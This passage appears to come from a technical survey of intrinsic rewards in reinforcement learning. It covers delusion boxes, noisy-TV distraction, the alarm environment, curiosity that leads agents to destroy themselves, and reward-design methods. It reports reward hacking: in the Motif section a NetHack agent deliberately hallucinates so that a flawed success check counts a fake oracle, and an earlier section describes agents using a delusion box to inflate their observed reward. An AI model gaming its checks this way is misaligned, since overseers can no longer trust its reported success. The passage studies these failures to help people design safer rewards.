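Ring and Orseau call these "arguments" rather than proofs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that they are incomplete. The arguments assume the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as necessary, which may be a strong assumption. If an agent expects to earn 0.99 per step without the box, the formula guarantees that it will use the box only once it is 99% sure the box exists, and it has little reason to investigate.

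The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is also narrow. It covers an agent that already knows how the true world responds to its actions, although its utility still depends on the prior ρ, and it shows only that this agent will not *consistently* use the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, but an agent that never deceives itself can still be useless or dangerous to everyone else. The utility −ρ(h) contains no term for what anyone wants, so the agent might take a house apart if it could learn a great deal by doing so.

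Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking is too specialised to solve the problem for agents whose goals people have designed. He proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. If the goal is a clean kitchen, a fake picture of one doesn't make the kitchen in the model any cleaner. This requires an accurate model, but he argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The designer still has to specify which part of a learned model represents the kitchen.

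The arguments also treat the world as a deterministic program, and for the knowledge-seeking agent this matters most.

### Knowledge and noise

Suppose the agent with eight possible worlds also has a television that shows one of 32 channels at random. In a random world, ρ(h) becomes the probability that the agent assigned to its history. One look at the television divides ρ(h) by 32, whereas looking up all three facts divides it by only 8. If the agent has ten steps, its best plan is to watch television for all ten and never look up the facts.

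The same happens to an agent that maximises −log ρ(h), the total surprise of its history. As with the coin tosses in the previous section, its average surprise is the information it gains plus the noise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that seeking surprise and seeking information are equivalent in deterministic environments, which have no noise. In random environments the two goals differ, because noise also counts as surprise. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent eventually act optimally, each by its own measure, in every deterministic computable environment.

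In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an agent that maximises expected information gain, the reward that VIME approximates with a neural network. They prove that the agent does not count noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. In *AIXIjs* (2017), Aslanides compared an information-seeking agent with two agents that sought improbable observations, using a grid world where a tile next to the starting position emitted random observations. The two agents that sought improbable observations stayed at the tile and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

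The guarantee about actions not taken applies only to what could happen from the agent's current state. If its first move permanently closed off an opportunity, the agent may never learn what it missed.

### The alarm environment

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built an environment around such a first move. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start the agent chooses between two permanent modes:

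- In inspection mode, the display reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, together with a random colour. It then goes blank.
- In play mode, the display first shows a random digit and colour. From then on, the agent chooses the digit by pressing one of two buttons, and the colour is random.

In both modes, every other observation after the start shows whether the alarm is ringing at that moment. The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing by playing with it.

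To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the history from one could stand in for the history from the other. A decoder takes the first history and produces an imitation of the second, using random numbers if necessary but without knowing which world is the true one. Let E be the history that one policy collects and T the history to be imitated. The error is

δ(E, T) = min over decoders G of max over worlds Q of d(G(E), T),

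where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. (Strictly, the minimum and maximum are an infimum and a supremum.) One policy is at least as good as another if, for every number of steps n, its history can imitate the other's first n steps as closely as anyone likes, given enough time to collect it. If the reverse fails, the first policy strictly dominates the second.

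Inspection strictly dominates play. A decoder with an inspector's history can copy the alarm reports and generate the rest of a player's history from the known rules of the display, but one with only a player's history can't recover the answer from the start. After a million silent steps, for example, the player's history looks the same whether the alarm is set for later or will never ring. The decoder must therefore answer the same way in both cases, and it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A policy that inspects with probability s has an error of exactly (1 − s)/2.

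### What the best policies choose

Viteri and colleagues found that, for most of the rewards they studied, the policies that maximise the reward pass up available information. Three of the results below come from the alarm, and the others from small environments where one action reveals an unknown bit. Guessing gives an error of ½.

| Reward | Environment | What the best policies do | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
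| Pseudo-count bonus, 64 or more steps | Alarm | Never inspect | ½ |
| Surprise, discounted | Alarm | Never inspect | ½ |
| Empowerment, discounted or average | Alarm | Never inspect | ½ |
| Entropy of actions and next states | Five states | Read the bit one time in three | ⅓ |
| Entropy of states visited | Three states | Never read the bit | ½ |
| DIAYN | Five states | Read the bit at most half the time | ¼ to ½ |

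The count bonus for the nth sighting of a label is 1/√n, so it falls more slowly if the agent spreads its observations over several labels. Over 10,000 steps, an inspecting agent sees almost only zeros and earns about 200, whereas an agent that plays and always presses the same button earns about 337. Over infinitely many steps, both totals are infinite and both averages per step are zero, so neither measure distinguishes the two policies.

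The agent that seeks surprise gets 2 bits from the first observation in either mode. If it plays, it then gets another bit from the random colour at every second step. With γ = 0.99, this is worth about 50 bits, although there are only 2 bits to learn about the alarm. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because playing is the best policy for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

The empowered agent plays because its buttons control the digit, which gives it 1 bit of control at every second step. This is a weaker criticism of the reward than the others, because empowerment measures what an agent can do, and a decoder that imitates the display's history does not give the inspecting agent a working display. The result proves that seeking control can leave an agent with less knowledge, but someone who wanted a controllable machine might be happy with the empowered agent's choice.

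The maximum occupancy principle rewards the action-and-state entropy in the table. In the example, reading the bit leads to one definite state, and the alternative leads to either of two states at random. The best policy makes all three outcomes equally likely, so it reads the bit a third of the time. Rewarding the entropy of visited states also fails. Within any one world, reading the bit always leads to the same state, and with γ = 0.9 it gives an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1.37 for the alternative. DIAYN rewards recognisable skills and random actions within them, and every optimal set of skills reads the bit at most half the time.

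The severity of the alarm results depends on how Viteri and colleagues compare policies. They assume a prior in which the alarm has probability ½ of never ringing, ¼ of ringing at the first opportunity, ⅛ of ringing at the second, and so on. After ten silent reports, an agent that skipped inspection should assign a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to a future alarm. Averaged over this prior, the agent loses only time. Its error stays at ½ only because the comparison uses the worst-case world, and however long the agent waits, the alarm may be set for later.

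However, the underlying problem does not depend on a worst case. If a surprise-seeking agent had to choose permanently between learning one unknown bit and watching the television with a remote control, it would choose the television, no matter how one averages over worlds.

### Rewards for changing one's mind

A reward for changes in the agent's beliefs ignores the display, because playing with it changes no beliefs. Viteri and colleagues compare four such rewards, where q(Q) and p(Q) are the probabilities the agent gives to world Q before and after an observation:

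- information gain: Σ p log₂(p/q)
- Brier: Σ (p − q)²
- Hellinger: Σ (√p − √q)²
- absolute change: Σ |p − q|

With any discount factor below 1, the best policy for all four is to inspect the alarm. The differences appear in another environment, where the world consists of four unknown bits. One action reveals all four immediately. The other reveals three of them one at a time, and the agent never learns the fourth. Without discounting, the returns are:

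| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

Under the last two rewards, the agent does best by learning less. The absolute change from a single observation is at most 2, but each bit that halves the list of possible worlds gives a reward of 1, so the agent gets more reward by learning slowly. The first two rewards don't have this flaw. On average, information gain over many steps adds up to the total fall in uncertainty, whatever route the agent took, and the Brier reward adds up in the same way to the total rise in Σp².

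Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent's prior gives each of them some probability, a policy that strictly dominates another has a strictly higher undiscounted return under an information-gain or Brier reward. The same holds for the expected long-run increase in any continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. To see why, suppose a dominated policy earned almost as much. Its history could then be used to rebuild the better policy's history with a small average error. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1% means an error of at most 1.6% in any one world, so the better policy would not strictly dominate.

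Both conditions matter. The alarm example has infinitely many worlds, and without discounting every policy there eventually collects the full 2 bits, so information gain no longer favours inspection. A version of the theorem still holds for some infinite sets, roughly those in which every infinite sequence of worlds has a subsequence that converges to a world in the set. The alarm example doesn't meet this requirement because, as the delay grows, its worlds approach one where inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does, and that world isn't in the set.

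Discounting can also make a perfect maximiser learn less than it could. An agent might face an irreversible choice between learning one bit now and learning two bits, including that one, ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the second option is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 bits, so the agent takes the first.

The result is less settled for learning progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber's later version rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its stored history. Viteri and colleagues consider two buttons, one that reveals an unknown bit and another that returns a coin toss. The first result then repeats forever. A scoring rule without information about which button is which scores both kinds of history alike, so in at least one arrangement some optimal policy presses the wrong button. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens if the rule also has a description of the possible worlds.

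### A score that always works, and its price

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement, even when there are infinitely many worlds. It uses a list of finite histories T₁, T₂, … that other policies could have produced, rich enough to approximate all of them. If ℓⱼ is the error that remains when the agent's history imitates Tⱼ, the score is

J = 1 − Σ wⱼℓⱼ,

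where the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A policy that can imitate every other policy scores 1.

There may be no policy that minimises the error on every unknown at once. If the world has two unknown bits and the agent can read only one, reading the first with probability s and the second otherwise leaves errors of (1 − s)/2 on the first and s/2 on the second. Lowering one error raises the other, so no choice of s dominates another. The best policy then depends on how the errors are weighted, and the designer must still specify what is worth knowing to set those weights.

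No general method can compute the score either. Viteri and colleagues prove this even for the case of only two possible worlds, both computable and deterministic. For example, suppose a policy waits until a certain program halts and only then reads an unknown bit. If we could compute whether this policy scores like one that reads the bit or like one that never does, we could tell whether the program halts, and no algorithm can do that for all programs.

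The calculation is feasible in small cases. Viteri and colleagues planned three-step policies for 22 sets of four or eight worlds, then measured how well the resulting histories could imitate the hardest four-step history. Policies that minimised the average imitation error did better than Brier policies in 18 sets and worse in two. But they designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier test with criteria fixed in advance found no cases in which the new policies beat Brier policies. So there is little evidence yet that the new score is better in practice. The proofs are also new, and Viteri and colleagues disclose that AI assistants contributed to them. They supply computer-checkable formal versions of some.

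### Perfect policies and trained ones

A trained agent may never find the best policy. In the maze of Burda and colleagues, some agents with a television and a remote control still learned to reach the goal. The delusion box is even harder for an ordinary agent to exploit. AIXI would use it because it calculates that doing so yields more reward, but an agent that learns by trial and error must first find, by chance, a program that raises its reward. The idealised results do predict the direction in which further optimisation pushes an agent. If watching television earns more reward than exploring, a stronger learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to watch television.

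An agent with a poor final policy may still have learned a lot during training. Viteri and colleagues compare the histories that finished policies collect from a fresh start, and they note that the training data may contain more information. For example, someone who wants a map of the maze could use the data from early training, even though the final agent just stays in front of the screen.

The favourable results are harder to extend to approximations such as VIME. An ideal agent's information gains add up to the fall in its uncertainty because it updates its beliefs exactly and forgets nothing. A neural network updates inexactly and forgets some of what it has learned, so the theorem for finite sets of worlds does not cover these approximations.

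### Exploring until something breaks

An agent can also explore too much. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that in every computable environment, the value of the agent's policy eventually approaches the best value achievable from its current situation. The standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a pit meets it if no policy could do better from there.

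Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen to such an agent or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would give the agent at least some fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or eventually loses the ability to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that had lost this ability would have lost most others too.

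The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has carried out some plan, such as jumping off a roof, 20 times and never does so again. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the 21st jump, then give the maximum reward at every step afterwards. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent has seen, but an agent that never jumps again is far from optimal in it. To keep its guarantee, the agent must therefore jump again, and the same reasoning applies after any number of jumps. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 of them is about 0.7%, and this goes to zero as the jumps continue.

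The argument needs one assumption about the true environment, which is that the agent can't already be approaching maximal reward forever. If it were, it would gain nothing from another jump. Cohen and colleagues add that the existing agents with guarantees of this kind end up the same way even without the assumption. Of the three they describe, two have a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over time, and two explore by seeking information gain. That outcome is compatible with the finding that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, because an agent can avoid only the traps it foresees, and it may have to take an unfamiliar action to find out whether that action is a trap.

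AIXI doesn't have the guarantee and may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always pays 0.5, while a risky one either pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or never pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying it, possibly just before it would have started to pay.

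A sensible agent doesn't need to prepare for a world where the 21st jump leads to paradise, and an agent whose prior excludes such worlds escapes the theorem. But somebody then has to decide which worlds to exclude, and an agent that wrongly excludes one may never find the best policy. Today's trained agents avoid this dilemma because they have no guarantee of optimality in every environment, and most of them practise in games that restart after each death. This is less reassuring, because an agent like Burda and colleagues', which learned to jump over skulls for the novelty of it, has had no reason to learn that some mistakes are permanent.

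Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the actions. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. However, it is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. When it is not exploring, it still does whatever it believes will earn the most reward.

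## Adding an intrinsic reward to a task reward

Real agents plan only a few steps ahead, see only part of the world and run out of training time. Because of these limits, an agent can do better at the designer's task if it learns from a reward other than the task reward. An agent with unlimited computing power would need only the task reward, because it would find the best policy for the task, and no other reward could lead to a better one.

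### The optimal reward problem

A reward normally does two jobs at once: it scores the agent and it guides the agent's learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the two. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole history, as natural selection scores an animal's life, while a reward function r guides the learning. The optimal reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

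where h is the history the agent produces when it learns from r in an environment drawn from some distribution. The answer depends on the agent as well as the task, since two agents that learn differently produce different histories from the same reward.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal that lived for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave the animal −0.01 when it was only hungry and −0.05 when it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one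 also penalized thirst.

The animal learned by Q-learning, a standard method that would eventually find the best policy for fitness even without the penalty. But it had only one life, and with a reward for food alone it had to learn the value of water from meals that came many steps later. The penalty made drinking worthwhile immediately. Results depended heavily on the penalty's size and were best at a difference of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the animal free of thirst for much longer, but they rewarded this so heavily that it ate too little.

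The thirst penalty is specific to this task, so it is not an intrinsic reward in the sense used here. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found a similar benefit from a reward that does not refer to food. Their agent is a bird in a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

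The bird can see a worm only when it is standing on it. It plans far ahead, but its model treats the current observation as the full state, so it has no record of which corridors it has already searched. Its reward is

r = β_E × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term is a bonus for doing something it has not done recently. Here are the averages that Sorg and colleagues report, converted to worms per 200,000 steps:

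| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | about 2 |
| Random actions | 1,200 |
| Task reward plus the best recency bonus | 14,900 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 23,060 |

With the task reward alone, the bird did far worse than chance, presumably because it kept repeating a plan based on its faulty model. With the recency bonus, it reached 65% of the performance of the agent with a memory. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, so λ was nearly 7. The bird's planner used c when it compared possible actions, so the reward supplied some of the missing memory.

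In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm, which was up to 8 steps away, but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A bonus helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would have. When the bird could plan 8 or more steps ahead, the task reward already gave the best possible behaviour. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without such limits gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's own. If so, a bonus weight that suits a weak agent may be too high for a stronger one.

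### Learning the bonus by gradient

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that exhaustive search over reward functions does not scale. It defines the optimal intrinsic reward as the one that maximises the task reward when the agent uses it to learn, and it treats the intrinsic reward as something to learn too.

Gradient methods make the search practical by following the effect of the reward through the agent's learning. Suppose the bonus has adjustable parameters η and the policy has parameters θ. One learning step on task reward plus bonus changes the policy to

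θ′ = θ + δ × (gradient of J_task+bonus with respect to θ),

where δ is the step size. The designer scores the new policy on the task reward alone. Since θ′ depends on η, the chain rule gives

dJ_task(θ′)/dη = (dJ_task/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη).

A small change to η in this direction makes the learning step more useful for the task. The bonus can be anything, including a reward for behaviour that has no value to the designer, as long as it improves what the agent learns.

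In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) compute the gradient of an agent's fitness with respect to its reward function from one trajectory at a time, using a process similar to how networks with memory are trained. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime, and their method has formal convergence guarantees.

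Judging the bonus by the task reward guards against a bonus that distracts the agent, but it works poorly when rewards are sparse. For example, if an agent in a maze has never reached the goal, every nearby policy has an estimated task value of zero. The gradient is then also zero, so it can't be used to find a bonus that would help. Bonuses based on surprise or novelty avoid this problem because they can be computed without the task reward.

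### Lingering next to the goal

A bonus that the designer fixes in advance has no such check. Suppose an agent stands next to a goal that is worth 1 and ends the episode. If it waits instead, it earns a weighted bonus of b per step. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth

b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b,

so at any constant b above 0.01 the agent never goes to the goal. Even a plan to wait just one more step beats finishing now at the same threshold, because it earns b + 0.99 instead of 1. The agent can know exactly where the goal is and what it pays, and it will still stay away.

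Now let the bonus shrink with familiarity, so that the nth visit to the waiting place earns 0.1/√n. This stays above 0.01 until n reaches 100. The agent therefore lingers for about 100 visits and then leaves. For a goal worth g and a bonus of λ/√n, it leaves when

n = (λ/(g(1 − γ)))².

Halving the weight on the intrinsic reward cuts the delay to a quarter. A higher discount factor lengthens the delay, and with γ = 0.999 the agent lingers for about 10,000 visits. If it can move between ten equally good waiting places around the goal, it stays about ten times as long.

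Whether the damage lasts depends on when the count resets. If the count runs throughout training, the agent wastes those visits once and then heads straight for the goal. If it resets at the start of every episode, the agent lingers for about 100 steps in each one, however long it trains, and its policy earns a task return of 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 instead of 1.

### Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a map on which every location is new at the start. The task rewards are at the top and easy to reach, but the agent can raise its total reward by following a long corridor along the bottom and collecting novelty rewards.

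The effect of an intrinsic bonus varies across Atari games. Chen and colleagues trained agents with and without a random network distillation bonus. The bonus greatly improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge, as Burda and colleagues had also found, but in James Bond the agent trained on the task reward alone did much better. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison across Atari games, which found that intrinsic rewards do not consistently outperform ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

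They attribute these mixed results to the intrinsic reward displacing the task. That is plausible, but a lower score doesn't prove it. The distillation bonus fades as the agent's images become familiar, so the agent might spend too much of its training exploring even if the final optimum is harmless. Both problems produce the same poor score, but more training helps only if the bonus has delayed learning.

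### Fading, separating and constraining the bonus

The simplest remedy, which Barto and Şimşek suggested early on, is to reduce λ over time. In the lingering example, the agent leaves as soon as the weighted bonus falls below 0.01. But the designer has to choose the schedule, usually without knowing how long the agent will need to find the goal. The agent keeps lingering if the bonus fades too late, and must again choose among actions that all seem worthless if it fades too early. Chen and colleagues note that the best balance changes during training and differs between tasks, and that tuning it for each task often takes too many resources.

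In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) raise another objection to adding the rewards together. Many algorithms choose actions using learned estimates of each action's return, and these estimates still contain old bonuses after the designer changes the weight.

The lingering agent shows how slowly they can disappear. With b = 0.05, it estimates the value of waiting at 5 and the value of the goal at 1. Suppose the designer sets the bonus to zero. If each update replaces the old estimate entirely, the estimate for waiting falls by only 1% per update, and the goal looks better only after 161 updates. With a more typical learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 1,600 updates. Morere and Ramos say that persistent bonuses of this kind make agents explore too much and can make them oscillate between neighbouring states. The bonus also keeps changing as the agent learns,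 which makes the combined value harder to estimate from limited data.

They therefore estimate two values separately. Q is the expected return from the task reward and U the expected return from the exploration reward, and the agent chooses the action with the highest

Q + κU,

where κ sets the balance. For the lingering agent, Q is 1 for the goal and 0 for waiting forever, and U is 5 for waiting. With κ = 1 it waits. Set κ to zero and it walks to the goal on the next step, because nothing has to be unlearned. The designer can also stop exploration when a budget runs out, restart it if the agent seems stuck, or look at what the agent would do if it only exploited. In a continuous-control benchmark, Morere and Ramos report that a method built this way did better than methods that add the rewards. But someone still has to decide when to change κ.

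Chen and colleagues automate that decision with a constraint. The agent should maximise the sum of both rewards, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. A standard technique turns the constraint into a multiplier α ≥ 0, and the agent then maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward.

For the lingering agent with b = 0.05, the goal becomes more attractive than waiting once 1 + α exceeds 5.

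The true maximum of the task reward is unknown, so the algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the mixed policy with it. α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy and falls when it earns more, which increases the bonus's influence again. The two policies take turns collecting data that both can learn from, so the task-only policy can benefit from what the mixed policy discovers. However, the calculations assume that the two policies remain fairly similar.

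In both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, this method matched the better of the other two agents, and Chen and colleagues claim consistent gains across 61 Atari games. But the constraint is only as strong as the task-only policy. If that policy has missed a large reward, a mixed policy that has also missed it can still satisfy the constraint. Unlike a fixed schedule, the method doesn't require guessing the timing, but it does require training a second policy and relying on it as the standard of comparison.

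### A task that no bonus can displace

Some tasks require none of these precautions. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen proved this for a memory test in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026). The agent sees 10 symbols on a fixed schedule and must then reproduce them in reverse order. Its first mistake ends the episode. Every observation looks the same during the reproduction phase.

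Suppose the agent makes its mistake after three correct symbols. Its observations so far are the first part of what it would have observed after seven. The longer run earns more task reward, and it earns at least as much bonus if the bonus is never negative and depends only on the observations so far. The agent then gains nothing from a mistake, so for any weight λ ≥ 0 the best policies for the sum are exactly the best policies for the task.

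If the task rewards each correct symbol immediately, this holds for every discount factor γ. If the whole reward comes at the end, the proof requires γ above 0.9, because an agent with a low γ might fail early to get a smaller total reward sooner. In the experiments, neither of two bonuses changed any network's success rate by more than 8 percentage points.

The lingering agent's situation is the opposite, because success ends its bonus. Breakout is closer to the memory test, since curious agents see more by staying alive and hitting bricks. But the proposition applies to only one task, and it would not cover a bonus that depended directly on the agent's actions. The next section describes potential-based shaping, which restricts the form of the bonus instead of the task.

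### When the best policy is unchanged but training fails

An agent may not learn the best policy even when the added reward leaves that policy unchanged. Malegaonkar and colleagues also used a game with an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps. The agent therefore has to find the path by trial and error and remember what it has found.

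The researchers trained five kinds of network with memory and one without, adding one of two bonuses to the task reward with a weight of 0.03. E3B rewards observations that differ from those earlier in the episode. NovelD rewards the first visit to a place in an episode, if that place is sufficiently more novel than the previous one.

With a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no bonus, the networks with memory succeeded in 14 to 20% of test episodes. Adding the E3B bonus raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 17% to 63%, but raised that of an LSTM, an older design, only from 14% to 17%. The network without memory fell from 6% to nearly zero. Sorg and colleagues' bird also had no memory, but it could read the recency values when it planned. The memoryless network received the bonus only as a training signal and could not use it to recall where it had been.

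The experimenters then changed the task reward in three ways. The table gives the success rates of RetNet, another of the networks with memory, averaged over ten training runs:

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| The same as the first, plus a small payment for revisiting known tiles | 7% | 55% | 53% |
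| 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |

A perfect agent avoids every penalty in the second row, so the best policy is the same as in the first. Yet without a bonus, agents with any of the six kinds of network never reached the goal in 20 million training steps. They found tiles where they were safe from penalties and stayed among them.

Either bonus got most of the networks moving again. NovelD did so even though its average bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty for a step off the path. A bonus smaller than the penalty can evidently help, as long as it makes the agent leave the safe tiles often enough to discover what lies beyond them.

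The third row reverses the lingering example, since the distraction is now part of the task reward. Each revisit gives a reward of 0.1/128, and γ is 0.995, so revisiting tiles forever would have a return of only about 0.16. That is too little to distract an agent that can reliably reach the goal. But an agent that succeeds once in six or seven attempts can expect only about 0.15 from trying, while revisiting tiles can give up to 0.1 per episode without any skill. That may be why the networks without a bonus stopped making progress. The usual calculation compares the distraction with the best policy's return, but the agent can only compare it with the return it has learned to get so far.

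When the task reward already guided the agent along the path, adding E3B lowered average success across the five networks with memory from 48.6% to 38.6%, while adding NovelD raised it slightly, to 51.2%. Malegaonkar and colleagues explain that E3B gives a reward at every step, which interferes with a task reward that is already a good guide, whereas NovelD gives rewards rarely.

The results also depended heavily on the weight given to the intrinsic reward. In the original version of the game, two networks that had benefited from E3B at a weight of 0.03 failed completely at 0.1, although each had only one run at the higher weight, which was stopped after 5 million steps.

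### The hallucinated oracle

So far, the task reward has been the standard for judging the bonus. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which the task reward itself was the problem. The experiments used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a newly generated dungeon each time and short messages such as "The door opens." describe events.

Motif takes its intrinsic reward from a language model's opinions about these messages. Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of messages from recorded games and chose the better one or neither. Klissarov and colleagues then trained a small network to give each message a reward r, so that the model's probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 was

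e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

A difference of 1 between two messages' rewards corresponds to a 73% probability of preferring the message with the higher reward. When a message appears, the agent earns its reward if that reward exceeds a threshold. The agent earns less each time the same message recurs within an episode. The language model never plays the game and does not need to understand the controls.

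Motif's reward only loosely fits the definition of an intrinsic reward, because the standard prompt mentioned the score, gold, killing monsters and going deeper into the dungeon. But agents also scored well with a version whose prompt contained no information about NetHack. With the standard prompt, agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored highest. The score-trained agents rushed down into levels they were too weak to survive. With Motif's reward, agents learned to fight and stay alive, much as the simulated animal with a thirst penalty learned to drink.

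A much harder task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on the task reward alone learned nothing useful. Agents trained with Motif's reward added were scored as succeeding about 30% of the time, but Klissarov and colleagues watched them play and found that they almost never went past the first level.

The agents had learned to do the following instead:

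1. They survived on the first level, sometimes for thousands of steps, until they met a monster called a yellow mold.
2. They killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate. In this state, monsters look like characters from other parts of the game.
3. They found another monster and refrained from attacking it, even if it attacked them.
4. If they survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The program that scores the task checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, and declared success.

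Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour separately can produce misaligned behaviour together. The evidence that both rewards lead to aligned behaviour separately is thin. The agent with only the task reward did not cheat, but it did not succeed at the task either. A more capable agent might have found the yellow mold without Motif, since reaching the hallucinated oracle gave the same task reward as reaching the real one.

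The bonus gave the agent the skills to collect the task reward and does not seem to have displaced it. The easiest way to collect that reward exploited a mistake in the check for success. The NetHack agent altered what it saw, and the scoring program relied on the altered observations. Ring and Orseau's agents used a delusion box for the same purpose. The remedies for a distracting bonus would not have helped. An agent with κ = 0 would have had no reason to stop eating molds, and a constraint on the task reward would have been satisfied, because the agent was earning it.

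With a reworded prompt for the language model that kept nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The choice of prompt made no significant difference on the score task, so a designer who tested the prompts only there would have had no warning of this effect. Rewording a prompt is also an unreliable way to prevent cheating, since the agent could still get a reward of 50 from the false oracle and might find it again in another training run. The direct fix is to change the task reward. When Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting success while the agent was hallucinating, Motif still performed well, but with a lower success rate.

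## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent lingers next to its goal because waiting adds to its total bonus. Fading out or constraining the bonus reduces this problem. A designer can also build a bonus whose total is the same whatever the agent does, so that it guides individual steps without favouring any policy in the long run.

### The telescoping sum

Let Φ be a function that gives every state a number, called its potential. In potential-based shaping, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

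γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. (Porteus had published a version of the result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.)

To see why, add up the extra rewards over the first T steps with their discounts:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

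Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted with the same discount when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain in the sum. If the run goes on forever and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, and the agent's return is G − Φ(s₀) instead of G. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The same argument applies from any later state s, where shaping lowers the value of every available action by Φ(s).

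The shaped reward and the task reward are an unhackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. They rank all policies identically, as the theorem about unhackable pairs requires.

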